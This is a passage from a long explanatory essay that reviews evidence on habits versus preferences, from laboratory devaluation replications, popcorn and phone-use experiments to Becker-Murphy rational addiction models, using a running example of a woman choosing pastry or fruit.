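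The last two experiments repeated the snack task, one in New York and one in Amsterdam. During training, the three-day groups pressed the buttons an average of 8,642 and 11,407 times, and the one-day groups 1,897 and 2,105 times. All four groups pressed less for the food they had just filled up on, and the extra practice had no detectable effect on this reduction. In each experiment, the results were nearly four times as likely if practice had no such effect as if it did. The Amsterdam team also asked people which snack they still wanted and told them to respond only for that one, giving them 0.8 seconds per picture. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, people pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than three times for the other. The three-day group agreed more strongly that they had pressed without having to remember to. Practice may have made the pressing feel more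 automatic without making it less responsive to what people wanted.

de Wit and colleagues warn against reading too much into null results, since longer training or a slightly different task might have worked. They also learned from Tricomi about a detail missing from the original article. Participants had been told only on the first day that they didn't have to keep pressing if they wanted no more food. The one-day group therefore heard this on the day of the test, and the three-day group had heard it two days earlier. The original difference could have come from a fresher instruction in one group, although de Wit and colleagues suspect that the detail is minor.

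Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration*, ran the snack task with more than 300 people at four laboratories, with several of the original researchers taking part. They preregistered their hypotheses and main analyses so that they couldn't choose whichever analysis gave the best result. The amount of training made no significant difference at any site. They then pooled their results with those of the earlier snack experiments, including the original. The effect of devaluation on behaviour was 0.54 standard units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .23). A small effect of training remains possible, but the pooled results are very different from the original, in which sensitivity to devaluation seemed to disappear after extensive training.

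The remaining difference was the scanner, which is noisy, stressful and unlike anywhere else. Each of these features might encourage habits. Gera, Bar Or and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing habit learning in the human brain*, therefore had 123 people do the task in a scanner, about four times as many as in the original study. A journal had accepted their plan before they collected the data. They expected to find the effect but did not find it.

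| Experiment | People analysed | Practice compared | How the outcome lost its value | Stronger habit after more practice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricomi and colleagues | 31 | 1 or 3 days | Eating to satiety | Yes |
| de Wit and colleagues, shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per picture | Disconnected electrode | No |
| de Wit and colleagues, noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per picture | Removed earpiece | No consistent pattern |
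| de Wit and colleagues, coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | Coins that subtract points | No |
| de Wit and colleagues, snacks in New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | Eating to satiety | No |
| de Wit and colleagues, snacks in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | Eating to satiety | No |
| Pool and colleagues | Over 300 | 1 or 3 days | Eating to satiety | No |
| Gera and colleagues | 123 | 1 or 3 days | Eating to satiety | No |

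Changing the test hasn't helped much either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* describes an experiment that weakened the link between the action and the reward instead of spoiling the reward, but this also failed to detect a habit after three days of training. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* reports that neither giving people five times as many trials in a single session nor distracting them while they learned had any effect. The rat findings are also less uniform than they once seemed. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), the rats' sensitivity to the outcome appeared to grow with practice.

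### Already habitual, or still wanting the food?

If one day and three days of practice give the same result, it may be that neither creates a habit, or that one day is already enough. Pool and colleagues explored the second possibility after their planned analyses came out negative. They calculated how much more each person had cut back on the devalued food than on the other food. The scores seemed to come from two distinct groups of people. They counted a score near zero as a sign of habit, because it meant the person had treated the two foods alike.

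Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, report that most people in this study and in that of Gera and colleagues fell into the cluster that didn't adjust, even after one day of training. They also report that both teams concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training has little effect. Pool and colleagues claim more narrowly in their abstract that people with high levels of affective stress, such as anxiety, appeared to be habitual after moderate training, while those with lower levels started out goal-directed and became habitual with more practice.

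Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think neither version is right. They argue that even if a habit can start in one day, two more days should strengthen it, and a good test should detect the difference. They add that people who formed habits so fast would keep repeating behaviour they had learned in situations that were about to change. These arguments have some force, but they depend heavily on assumptions about how quickly people form habits, which is the point in dispute.

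Their own explanation is that many of the apparently habitual people still wanted the food. Participants didn't have to eat what they earned in the test, so being full gave them little reason to stop earning it. Some might have wanted the snack for later or believed that a high total meant they were doing well. Others might have pressed because they had nothing else to do. Some may never have been full, because they were embarrassed to eat so much in front of a researcher or wanted to finish early.

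The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the logit model because someone with no habit, whose liking for pastries had only fallen from 2 to 0.62, would choose exactly as Ana does. An experimenter who assumed that this person no longer liked pastries would mistake the remaining liking for a habit.

Other experiments suggest the problem is real. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe a study by Hogarth and Chase in which smokers who had just smoked their fill kept responding to cues for tobacco. The smokers knew they would want cigarettes again later. Schwabe and Wolf had found that people under stress were more likely to keep responding for a food they had eaten to satiety, which looked like evidence that stress promotes habits. When Buabang and colleagues instead made people averse to the taste of the food, both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. Eating to satiety can also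 reduce the appeal of both foods. A person who has lost interest in snacks generally will respond for both at similar rates, so her score will be near zero even though she is doing what she wants.

### Money in place of food

To test their explanation, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each worth the same amount of real money. One group completed two blocks of training on one day, and the other completed twelve blocks over three days. A message then announced that a crisis had struck and that collecting one of the two rewards, such as gold, would now cost participants money. Using money removed a possible reason to keep collecting an unwanted snack, which was to save it for later. The researchers excluded 16 of the 123 students because they hadn't learned which picture led to which reward, leaving 55 in the one-day group and 52 in the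 three-day group.

The first of the researchers' two preregistered predictions was that the amount of training would not affect how far people adjusted. They found no significant difference between the one-day and three-day groups (p = .166), and both cut back sharply on the reward that now cost them money. The p-value alone doesn't show that the amount of training has no effect, and a comparison of statistical models favoured no effect by only about 1.6 to 1. But the three-day group distinguished between the two rewards slightly more than the one-day group did, the opposite of what a growing habit would produce.

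Their second prediction, that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed cluster, was wrong. The preregistered cluster analysis again found two clusters, but this time the clearly sensitive one was larger, with 71 of the 107 people (66%). The label "insensitive" is too strong for the other 36, who on average adjusted about as much as the sensitive clusters in the earlier studies.

After three days of training, 12 of 52 people were in the less sensitive cluster, compared with 24 of 55 after one day. This doesn't fit well with the idea that practice creates habits in this task, whether quickly or slowly. The researchers suggest that people with more practice understood the task better and were less confused by the announcement. But the difference was only just statistically significant (p = .041), and the scores used to sort people are flawed because they depend on how fast people press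 to begin with. Someone who presses three times a second for both rewards and then slows to once a second for gold scores 2. Someone who presses once every five seconds for each reward and then stops pressing for gold scores only 0.2, so she looks habitual even though she has given up the reward that lost its value. The researchers found people like her in the "insensitive" cluster.

The most direct evidence about incomplete devaluation comes from analyses that weren't preregistered. After the announcement and before the test, people had rated how pleasant they found each reward. Those whose ratings distinguished more clearly between the two also changed their behaviour more, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues also reanalysed the data from the two snack studies, comparing people's change in behaviour with the change in how much they liked each food. The correlations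 were 0.20 in Pool and colleagues' data and 0.28 in Gera and colleagues' data. How much less hungry people had become made no significant difference, perhaps because they could be full and still like the food.

These correlations support the explanation, but they are modest. Squaring them gives a rough measure of the variation in behaviour that the ratings account for, which is about 10% in the money study, 4% in the multisite study and 8% in the scanner study. A single rating is a crude measure of what someone wants, so the true relationship may well be stronger. But the data don't show that everyone who kept pressing did so because they still wanted the reward. Some people may have paid little attention both when rating the rewards and when pressing the buttons.

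The study also had no group that ate to satiety, so we can't tell whether more people adjusted because the devaluation was more complete or because the researchers announced it so plainly that everyone stopped to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reply that the experiments showing stronger habits after longer training also relied on explicit instructions. The researchers also looked for a link with stress and found none.

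The claim that a single day of this task creates habits now looks weak. Its supporters inferred it from exploratory analyses of people who kept pressing, and incomplete devaluation explains at least some of that pressing. But the 2026 study doesn't rule out that people in these experiments had formed habits, because they set their own pace throughout the test and may have overridden those habits.

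### Habits under time pressure

Forced-response experiments take away the time people need to overrule a habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe one by Hardwick and colleagues (2019) in which people practised the correct response to each of four stimuli, some in a single session and others over four days. The researchers then changed the correct responses for two of the stimuli and controlled how long people had to prepare. People with more practice made the old response more often when they had little time, but the amount of practice made no difference when they had longer.

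Other laboratories have found similar effects. Martínez-López and colleagues found that people with more practice took longer to produce the new response, even when they got it right. Luque and colleagues found that people under time pressure slowed down more when they had to change their response because an outcome had lost its value, and that this slowing increased with training. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people switched between two sets of learned responses. Those with extensive training were more biased towards the set they had practised more, but mainly when they responded within about half a second to one second. By about three seconds the bias had largely gone. The extra training is therefore unlikely to have simply tired people out or made them careless, since they would then have done badly at any speed.

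Time pressure alone doesn't always reveal habits. In two of the experiments by de Wit and colleagues, people had a second or less to respond, and practice still had no effect. One possible reason is that people only had to hold back a response in these experiments, whereas in the forced-response experiments they had to make a different one. Du and Haith have proposed that practice makes the selection of a response habitual more readily than the decision to start moving. If so, tests in which people only have to hold back a response will tend to miss habits.

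The experiment by Hardwick and colleagues also differs from Ana's situation. Their participants wanted to respond correctly throughout, and the researchers changed which response was correct. The participants' errors show that a familiar cue can prompt an action that conflicts with what a person is trying to do, but not that the action would survive a change in what the person wants. The experiment by Luque and colleagues comes closer because an outcome lost its value, but the habit appeared as a delay before people responded correctly.

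On their own, these results would suggest that Ana has nothing to worry about, because she has several seconds at the counter. But laboratory habits may be much weaker than hers. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* points out that people form everyday habits over weeks or months, practising at intervals rather than in a few long sessions, and that these habits depend heavily on a familiar setting. The laboratory is new to most participants. Ana is also free to think about something else while she picks up her breakfast.

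### Whether different tests measure the same habit

Nebe and colleagues gave their participants four established tests of habit, including the snack task and another devaluation task, in addition to the two tasks that varied repetition separately from reward. If all the tests measured a single tendency, people who scored high on one should usually have scored high on the others, but Nebe and colleagues found no evidence of this. People's scores also did not correlate with their answers to questionnaires about their daily habits.

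Habit may not be a single trait, or some of the tests may be poor. In the snack task, the researchers trained people for only one day, assuming that further training wouldn't strengthen the habit. If many of them still wanted the snack, their scores partly reflected appetite and couldn't be expected to agree with a measure of repetition. De Wit and colleagues cite a related problem for the theory that habits are cached values. In several studies, people who planned more in a separate learning task adjusted better to devaluation, but how much people relied on cached values made no difference to how well they adjusted.

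### Checking that each person's preference has changed

Most devaluation studies check that people like the outcome less afterwards, but usually only on average. Suppose ten people fill up on crisps, and six of them lower their rating by five points while the other four don't change theirs. The average falls by three points, so the devaluation appears to have worked. The four who still like crisps then keep pressing for crisps, and the researchers conclude that 40% of the group are habitual. To justify that conclusion, they would need to show that those four people had stopped wanting crisps.

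Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend that researchers measure the change in the outcome's value for every participant and include it in their analysis. They also advise making the outcome clearly unpleasant or costly, and removing any other reason to pursue it. Ratings help, but they are stated preferences, and people may answer as they think they should. A recent brain-imaging study, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, used a check based on behaviour. People earned gold and silver coins for separate virtual piggy banks, then learned that one bank was full. Before the main test, they could collect coins directly, without the pictures that had accompanied them in training. Anyone who still collected the useless coins had probably misunderstood or still wanted them. If someone ignored those coins during the check but worked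 for them once the pictures returned, the case for a habit would be much stronger.

Even then, the person's habit might be no stronger than anyone else's, and she might just be unusually bad at acting on her preferences. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often keep responding after devaluation, and some psychologists have taken this as a sign of excessive habit. But de Wit and colleagues cite a study in which patients' difficulty correlated with how poorly they knew which action led to which outcome, not with how well they had learned to respond to each cue. They may have failed to adjust because they didn't connect the action with the outcome they no longer wanted.

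## Persistence of everyday behaviour after attitudes and intentions change

Laboratory experiments have mostly failed to show that a few days of practice make people keep working for something they no longer want, but everyday habits may be harder to drop. Researchers have studied everyday habits by finding people who already have one and then making its outcome less appealing, changing what they intend to do, or following them when their surroundings change.

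### Stale popcorn at the cinema

In two experiments published in 2011, the psychologists David Neal, Wendy Wood, Mengju Wu and David Kurlander tested whether people who usually eat popcorn at the cinema would eat it even when it was stale. For the first, they recruited 98 people on their way into a film at a campus cinema and gave each a bottle of water and a box of about 62 grams of popcorn. They randomly assigned people to get popcorn made either an hour or a week earlier. Everyone watched 15 minutes of trailers, supposedly to rate them, and the researchers then weighed the leftover popcorn. Another 60 people received the same popcorn in a campus meeting room, where they watched music videos. Afterwards people rated the popcorn and reported how often they ate popcorn at the cinema, on a seven-point scale from "never" to "always". The researchers used this second answer to measure habit.

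On average, people rated the fresh popcorn 3.6 out of 7 and the stale popcorn 2.7. Those with strong habits disliked the stale popcorn as much as everyone else did, but in the cinema they ate about 63% of the box whether it was fresh or stale. In the meeting room, people with equally strong habits ate about half as much stale popcorn as fresh.

The second experiment tested 89 people, entirely in the cinema. Each box had a handle that people had to hold with one hand while eating with the other. Some ate with their usual hand and some with the wrong one, which is awkward and makes it harder to eat without thinking. Those with strong habits ate at least as much stale popcorn as fresh with their usual hand, but less of it with the wrong hand.

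The table gives the estimated difference in how much of the box people ate when the popcorn was stale rather than fresh, in percentage points. A negative number means they ate less when it was stale. Weak and strong habits are one standard deviation below and above average habit strength.

| Setting | Weak habit | Average habit | Strong habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, cinema | −30.0 (p = .001) | −19.9 (p = .001) | −9.7 (p = .16) |
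| Study 1, meeting room | −11.2 (p = .07) | −17.2 (p = .001) | −23.2 (p = .003) |
| Study 2, usual hand | −11.6 (p = .05) | −1.4 (p = .65) | +8.8 (p = .13) |
| Study 2, wrong hand | 0.0 (p = .998) | −6.4 (p = .048) | −12.9 (p = .06) |

The −9.7 difference for strong-habit eaters in the first cinema was not significant, but its 95% interval runs from about −23 to +4, so they could have cut back as much as the people in the meeting room did. The second experiment's usual-hand condition repeats the first cinema condition, so we can average the two estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. On that average, strong-habit eaters ate about 1 point more of the stale popcorn, with an interval from 7 points less to 10 points more. They probably cut back little, if at all, while people with weak habits cut back by 30 and 12 points. But the two strong-habit estimates have opposite signs and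 are further apart than would usually happen by chance, so the average may be misleading.

The researchers mainly tested whether habit changed people's sensitivity to staleness differently in the two settings. The result was only just significant in the first experiment (p = .043), and the corresponding test in the second was not much stronger (p = .029). The published estimates imply a p-value of about .08 for the effect of habit within the first cinema alone. The full test falls below the usual threshold of .05 partly because people with stronger habits were, if anything, fussier than others in the meeting room, whereas the theory predicts only that their habits shouldn't matter there.

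The measure of habit is also weak, because one question about frequency can't distinguish habit from a lasting reason to eat popcorn. In the second experiment, frequent eaters were more likely to choose descriptions of eating popcorn such as "part of the movie experience" over plainer ones such as chewing. Perhaps they wanted popcorn with a film even if it tasted bad, which would explain why they ate it in the cinema and not in the meeting room. This desire explains the effect of switching hands less easily, although people may bother only with the mouthfuls they enjoy when each one takes more effort.

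People in both experiments ate more popcorn if they liked it more, and the researchers found no evidence that this depended on habit. They concluded that habit worked independently of liking. But the same result suggests that liking also influenced people with strong habits, at least when the two conditions are combined. When the researchers controlled for liking, their main result weakened to p = .07 in the first experiment and p = .13 in the second, though they note that the second had little power to detect an effect.

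The selection of participants may also have affected the results. The researchers recruited the meeting-room group separately, through flyers, so the two groups may have differed in more than their surroundings. They also excluded 31 people across the two experiments who refused the popcorn or ate none, because those people hadn't tasted it. If any of them refused because it looked or smelled stale, the analysis left out people who had acted on their preferences.

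There doesn't seem to be a published direct replication. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, says that the persistence of habits that no longer serve people's goals "does not reliably replicate to humans in real-world contexts". But two of the three studies Gardner cites, the laboratory experiments by de Wit and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, didn't test habits that people already had before the experiment. The popcorn experiments did, and their results are suggestive but fragile.

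### Changing what people intend

The popcorn researchers made an outcome worse, but many more experiments have tried to change what people intend to do, for example by persuading them to exercise. An intention is a plan to act, so it is closer to behaviour than a preference is.

*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a control group. The treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but showed more of the intended behaviour than only about 64%.

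We should expect some shortfall. McDermott (2016) reports an average correlation of .53 between people's intentions and their behaviour. If that correlation reflects the effect of intention, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations should change behaviour by 0.53 × 0.66, or about 0.35 standard deviations. The experiments found almost exactly that, so the shortfall can be explained without assuming that habits are especially resistant to change. Intention is only one influence on behaviour, along with habit, money, time, other people and forgetfulness. Errors in measuring intention also weaken the correlation.

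The agreement between the two figures could be a coincidence. *The Intention-Behavior Gap* points out that a correlation doesn't establish how much behaviour would change if someone altered the intention. McDermott also contrasts the 47 experiments with a later meta-analysis by Rhodes and Dickau, which found a weaker link for physical activity. Intentions change too, so a person who planned on Monday to go running on Thursday may have dropped the plan by Wednesday. Jekauc (2025) calls for research methods that can follow such changes. Without them, researchers may count some people who dropped an intention as having failed to act on it.

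Gersema, in *Wendy Wood of psychology explores why some products fade away*, describes a survey of 150 people who had each bought something they expected to use regularly but then hardly used. For about a quarter of the products, the owners said they had fallen back on old routines, such as carrying a favourite old handbag instead of the new one. An observer might wrongly infer that the handbag's owner had never really wanted the new one. In a four-week trial of a fabric spray, students who planned how to fit it into their laundry routine used it most. But the survey relied on people's own explanations, and students who were keener on the spray may have been more likely to make a plan. Procter & Gamble, which sells household products, partly funded the research.

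### Past behaviour as a predictor

If habits sustain behaviour, what people did before should help to predict what they do next, even after we account for their intentions. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and Intention in Everyday Life*, reviewed research on this question and concluded that past behaviour predicts future behaviour directly when people have practised the behaviour well and do it in a constant setting. They attribute this to habit. When people have had less practice or the setting is unstable, they have to decide consciously what to do, so their intentions matter more.

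Ji and Wood (2007), in *Habitual purchase and consumption*, apply the same idea to shopping and argue that a familiar setting can prompt a purchase without any supporting intention. They quote the psychologist Harry Triandis, who proposed in the 1970s that intention alone controls a new behaviour and that habit very probably takes over after many repetitions.

Past behaviour may also predict future behaviour because it reflects preferences that the questionnaire missed. Suppose habit plays no part, and a person's stated intentions, her behaviour last month and her behaviour next month all reflect the same lasting preference. Each measure also contains its own unrelated noise, which varies between people as much as the preference does. Any two of the three measures then have a correlation of .5, and a regression that predicts next month's behaviour from the other two gives each a standardised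 weight of one third. Past behaviour would seem to matter as much as intention, even though it had no effect on later behaviour.

Even without habit, past behaviour would predict future behaviour better in stable settings than in unstable ones, because the price, the distance and the company also stay the same. And if nearly everyone who does something daily also intends to do it, their intentions vary too little to predict their behaviour well. Direct tests of whether strong habits weaken the link between intention and behaviour have had mixed results. Past behaviour is useful for forecasting, but these studies therefore can't establish how much of its predictive power comes from habit.

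### Students who changed university

A move can separate habits from the settings that prompt them. In *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005) studied the exercise, newspaper reading and television watching of students who transferred to a new university. Students' habits survived the move only when some feature of the usual setting stayed the same, and some students who lost the old setting began to act on their intentions instead. When a behaviour had not been habitual, students acted on their intentions whether or not the setting had changed.

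This fits the definition of habit well. Someone who watched television in the evening because a particular sofa prompted her to would lose that prompt when she moved, while someone who planned each evening's viewing could keep doing so. It is also harder to explain by lasting tastes alone, since the students' tastes would not have changed with the move.

But the researchers didn't choose which students' settings would change, and a move changes more than cues. If the old gym was next door and the new one is across town, a student might stop exercising because getting there takes longer, even if exercise was never a habit. New friends might also change what she wants to do in the evening. An experiment that changed only the cue would be more convincing.

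### Paying people to use their phones less

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a phone-use experiment that avoids the main problem with past behaviour, because the researchers changed it at random. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram and measured their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. While the payments lasted, this group used the apps for 56 minutes a day less than the control group, or 39% less.

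When the payments stopped, people lost their original reason for cutting back, but they still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. About a third of the original reduction remained in the first period and about a fifth in the second. If the effect kept shrinking at the same rate, it would halve roughly every four and a half weeks, though this estimate is based on only two rounded figures.

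Because the payments were randomly assigned, lasting differences in taste between the groups can't explain this. Using the apps less in one period caused people to use them less in the next. Allcott and colleagues call this habit formation, in the economic sense that consumption today increases demand tomorrow. Their result doesn't establish that cues were responsible, since some people may have found other things to do in the evening or discovered that they didn't miss Instagram.

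The researchers also offered some participants, chosen at random, an app feature that let them set daily limits on their future use. Although they weren't paid to do so, 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them until the experiment ended. Access to the feature reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence of self-control problems, meaning that people use the apps more than they would have chosen in advance. Someone with a habit but no self-control problem would have less reason to set limits.

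Their model gives habit and self-control separate terms. Past use builds up a stock s, according to

s(next period) = ρ × (s + x),

where x is current use and ρ is between 0 and 1. A larger stock makes further use more valuable. Temptation is a separate amount γ, which raises the appeal of each minute when the person picks up her phone, but not when she plans ahead. The experiment with payments mainly measures the first process, and the one with limits mainly measures the second.

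The best-known figure from this research is that self-control problems account for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is the model's prediction of how much less people would use the apps in the long run if they had no self-control problems but could still form habits, so it doesn't measure how much phone use is habit. Without habit formation, the researchers' cautious estimate of the effect of self-control problems is the 22 minutes that the limits saved. The model's estimate is more than twice as large because giving in today also increases demand tomorrow.

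In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) say that habit formation doesn't necessarily make people worse off, since it could reflect learning or an investment that benefits them. The 31% is also an average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

People seemed to know about their habits without taking them much into account when making choices. Those who were going to be paid correctly predicted that they would still be using the apps less after the payments ended. If they had taken this fully into account, they would have started cutting down early to make the paid period easier. Allcott and colleagues told them about the payments three weeks in advance, but before the payments began they cut down only 12% as much as the model predicts for fully forward-looking people.

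The sizes of these effects are less certain than the persistence itself. The experiment began early in the coronavirus pandemic, participants volunteered for it, and the surveys guided people through setting their limits. The long-run estimates assume that demand is linear and that the stock decays at a constant rate. Platforms have also changed since 2020, especially with the spread of short videos.

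### How often habits and intentions part

A habit can mislead an observer about what someone wants only if the habit differs from what she wants. Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, estimated how often the two differ by prompting 105 people in the UK and Australia by phone six times a day for a week. At each prompt, people reported what they were doing, whether they had started it automatically, whether they were doing it automatically, and whether they had intended to do it.

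They had started 65% of their actions out of habit and carried out 88% at least partly out of habit. The 65% figure matters more here because an observer inferring preferences wants to know why someone chose one action over another.

Earlier estimates were lower, but they inferred habit largely from repetition, whereas Rebar and colleagues asked people whether their actions felt automatic. The higher figure therefore doesn't mean that life has become more habitual. Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*, counted behaviour as habitual if people did it almost daily in a stable setting, and found that people were often thinking about something else while they did it. Mazar (2022) cites an estimate of 43% from an experience-sampling study, and Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt cite one of 47% from a diary study.

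Most habitual actions in the 2025 study were also intended. The news site Silicon Canals reports that about 46% of actions were both habitual and intended, 17% were habitual but not intended, and 30% were intended but not habitual, which leaves about 7% that were neither. On these figures, people intended about 73% of the actions they started out of habit. Rebar (2025), in *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*, puts this share slightly lower, at 67%.

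People intended 76% of all their actions, so if habit and intention were unrelated, about 48% of actions would have been both habitual and intended. The observed overlap was 46%, and people intended a slightly larger share of their non-habitual actions (about 81%) than of their habitual ones. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by "autopilot", not choice, finds new study* (2025) suggests that the overlap arises because people form habits that support their goals and often disrupt those that don't. The overlap isn't evidence for that explanation, though it may be true.

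The 17% is only a rough guide to how often habits conflict with what people want. It includes actions that people planned neither to do nor to avoid, such as glancing out of a window, so the share that went against a preference could be much smaller. The figure could also be too low, because people may have told Rebar and colleagues that they intended things they really did out of habit. In two studies in *Illusory Feelings, Elusive Habits*, one on helping and one on students' coffee drinking, habit predicted behaviour at least as well as inner states such as mood, but people's explanations emphasised the inner states.

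The sample was also small and made up of volunteers. *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?* (McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues, 2024), which appears to use the same sample, reports that 71% were women and that the average age was 35. According to Silicon Canals, the researchers suspected that they had missed many of the briefest habits, such as locking a door, which are over before anyone can answer a message.

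Even a habit that agrees with a preference can distort an estimate of how strong the preference is. Once Ana was used to taking fruit, an observer who ignored the habit would correctly infer that she prefers fruit, but would greatly overestimate how much inconvenience she would put up with to get it.

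## Habit formation as a change in preferences

Psychologists usually describe habit as competing with preference. Many economists instead treat it as one way preferences form. In their models, what a person consumed in the past changes what she wants now. If years of eating pastries have strengthened Ana's taste for them, she takes one this morning because she now wants it more than the fruit, so her behaviour hasn't outlasted her preference.

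### Changing tastes or growing skill

Pollak (1970) presented an early version of this idea in *Habit Formation and Dynamic Demand Functions*, where a consumer's demand depends on what she consumed before. His consumers are myopic, so they don't consider how today's purchases will affect tomorrow's tastes. In *Habit formation and long-run utility functions* (1976), he found that a single utility function can account for what people buy once their habits have settled, but only under certain conditions. We therefore can't assume that even settled purchases follow from one stable ranking.

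Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, objected to explaining behaviour by a change in tastes, because the economist then has nothing more to say. They proposed to treat tastes as stable and to look for changes in costs instead. For example, someone who hears a lot of good music tends to want more of it. Stigler and Becker argue that her taste only appears to change, because she wanted musical appreciation all along and has become better at producing it. Each hour of listening builds a skill, which they call consumption capital, and makes the next hour more rewarding. Appreciation now takes her less time, which lowers its cost, so she consumes more of it.

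With heroin, past use has the opposite effect. In their account, the user wants euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If his demand for euphoria isn't very sensitive to its cost, he will use more heroin over time while getting less euphoria.

They explain ordinary habit as a way to save on the cost of making decisions. Suppose a shopper can either search for the lowest price p, at a cost of C, or return to the shop she found last time, where the price rises by a fraction g with each purchase. Her total costs are lowest if she makes about

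r = √(2C / (g × p))

purchases between searches. If searching takes 50 cents' worth of time, the item costs $4 and g is 1%, she should search on every fifth purchase. In between, she will sometimes pay more than she needs to, but she would lose more by searching every time.

Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Whether the music lover has a new taste or a new skill makes little difference to someone trying to infer her preferences. Either way, she now chooses the concert because she will get more out of it.

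### A stock of past consumption

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, turned consumption capital into what became the standard model. A person's satisfaction depends on her present consumption c of the habit-forming good, her stock S of past consumption and her consumption of everything else. If we count time in periods, the stock follows the rule

S(next period) = (1 − d) × S + c,

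where d is the share of the stock that fades each period. The phone-use model of Allcott and colleagues has a very similar rule.

Suppose Ana eats the same quantity of pastries every month, c = 1, and a fifth of her habit stock fades each month, so d = 0.2. Her stock settles at c / d = 5, where the amount that fades equals the amount she adds. If she then gives up pastries, the stock falls to 4 after one month, 3.2 after two and 2.56 after three, about half its original level.

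To put this into the logit model, we can assume that the value of the pastry over the fruit is −1 when Ana has no stock, and that each unit of stock adds 0.324. With a stock of 5, the value is +0.62, the same as the naive formula gave. After three months at a branch office that serves only fruit, it would be −0.17, and if she then had a choice, she would take the pastry on about 46% of mornings. On this account, both values correctly describe what she wants at the time. The account does not settle whether a taste acquired in this way deserves as much weight as any other.

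The repetition model of habit could produce the same numbers. If d equals the learning rate for habit, and c is 1 when Ana repeats the action and 0 when she doesn't, then d × S follows the same path as the repetition strength H. The same equation can therefore have a different interpretation in each theory. Miller and colleagues treat H as separate from value, whereas Becker and Murphy treat S as part of what makes the pastry valuable to Ana.

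### When a larger stock increases consumption

A larger stock doesn't always lead a person to consume more. It may make the next unit more attractive, but someone who looks ahead also considers what that unit will do to her later. Becker and Murphy show that consumption rises with the stock if

(σ + 2δ) × u_cS > −u_SS.

Here u_cS is how much an extra unit of stock adds to the value of consuming a little more now. For a harmful good, −u_SS measures how quickly the harm from each further unit of stock grows, including any harm to her earnings. She discounts the future at rate σ, and δ is the continuous-time counterpart of d.

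Suppose u_cS is 1, −u_SS is 0.4 and σ is 0.05. If δ is 0.2, the left side is 0.45, which is greater than 0.4, so past consumption increases present consumption, and Becker and Murphy would call the good addictive for her. If δ is 0.1, the effects of consumption last longer, but the left side is 0.25, so she consumes less as her stock grows. With δ still at 0.1, the good would be addictive for a more impatient person whose σ is 0.25. For a completely myopic person, any positive u_cS is enough to make the good addictive.

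When the effect is strong, there can be a threshold level of the stock. Above it, consumption adds to the stock faster than the stock fades, and both keep growing, perhaps until they settle at a high level. Below it, consumption falls to nothing. This makes moderate use hard to sustain, which is how Becker and Murphy explain why people often have to end strong addictions abruptly. Temporary stress can also have a lasting effect, by pushing someone over the threshold and leaving her with a large stock. Becker and Murphy apply this to soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam, although they note that most gave them up after coming home. Going home reduced the soldiers' stress, but it also took them away from the places where they had used drugs, so a theory based on cues could explain the same recovery.

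The model leaves little room for conflict between what people do and what they want. Becker and Murphy compare smokers who say they want to quit but can't with single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, the smokers will quit when they find a way to make the long-term benefits sufficiently outweigh the short-term disadvantages. Ana's claim to prefer fruit might then mean that she would like a smaller pastry stock, even though today's pastry is still worth taking.

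This interpretation doesn't fit everyone. Becker and Murphy assume that people follow a consistent plan, and someone who does so has no reason to restrict her later choices. Yet most people in the phone experiment who could limit their future use did so. At least some people therefore seem to have a conflict that the stock alone can't explain.

### What would distinguish a stock from a cue

Becker and Murphy regard the response to announced future prices as a major way to distinguish forward-looking from myopic habit formation. Suppose a person consumes a good over two days, and each unit she consumes today adds 0.5 to the value of each unit tomorrow. On either day, the value of one more unit falls by 1 for each unit already consumed that day. She doesn't discount the future, and she learns today that tomorrow's price will rise by 0.3. If she looks ahead, she cuts her consumption by 0.2 units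 today and 0.4 tomorrow, because a taste for the good is less useful when the good is expensive. If she is myopic, she changes nothing today and consumes 0.3 units less tomorrow.

A cue-driven habit wouldn't respond to the announcement either, so the absence of a response can't distinguish it from the stock model with a myopic consumer. A change of place can, because it may remove the cue but doesn't remove the person's stock of past consumption. A change in the quality of the outcome can too. In the stock model, a person takes present quality into account, so if the pastries became unpleasant, Ana would cut back at once, although a large stock might still leave her preferring them to fruit.

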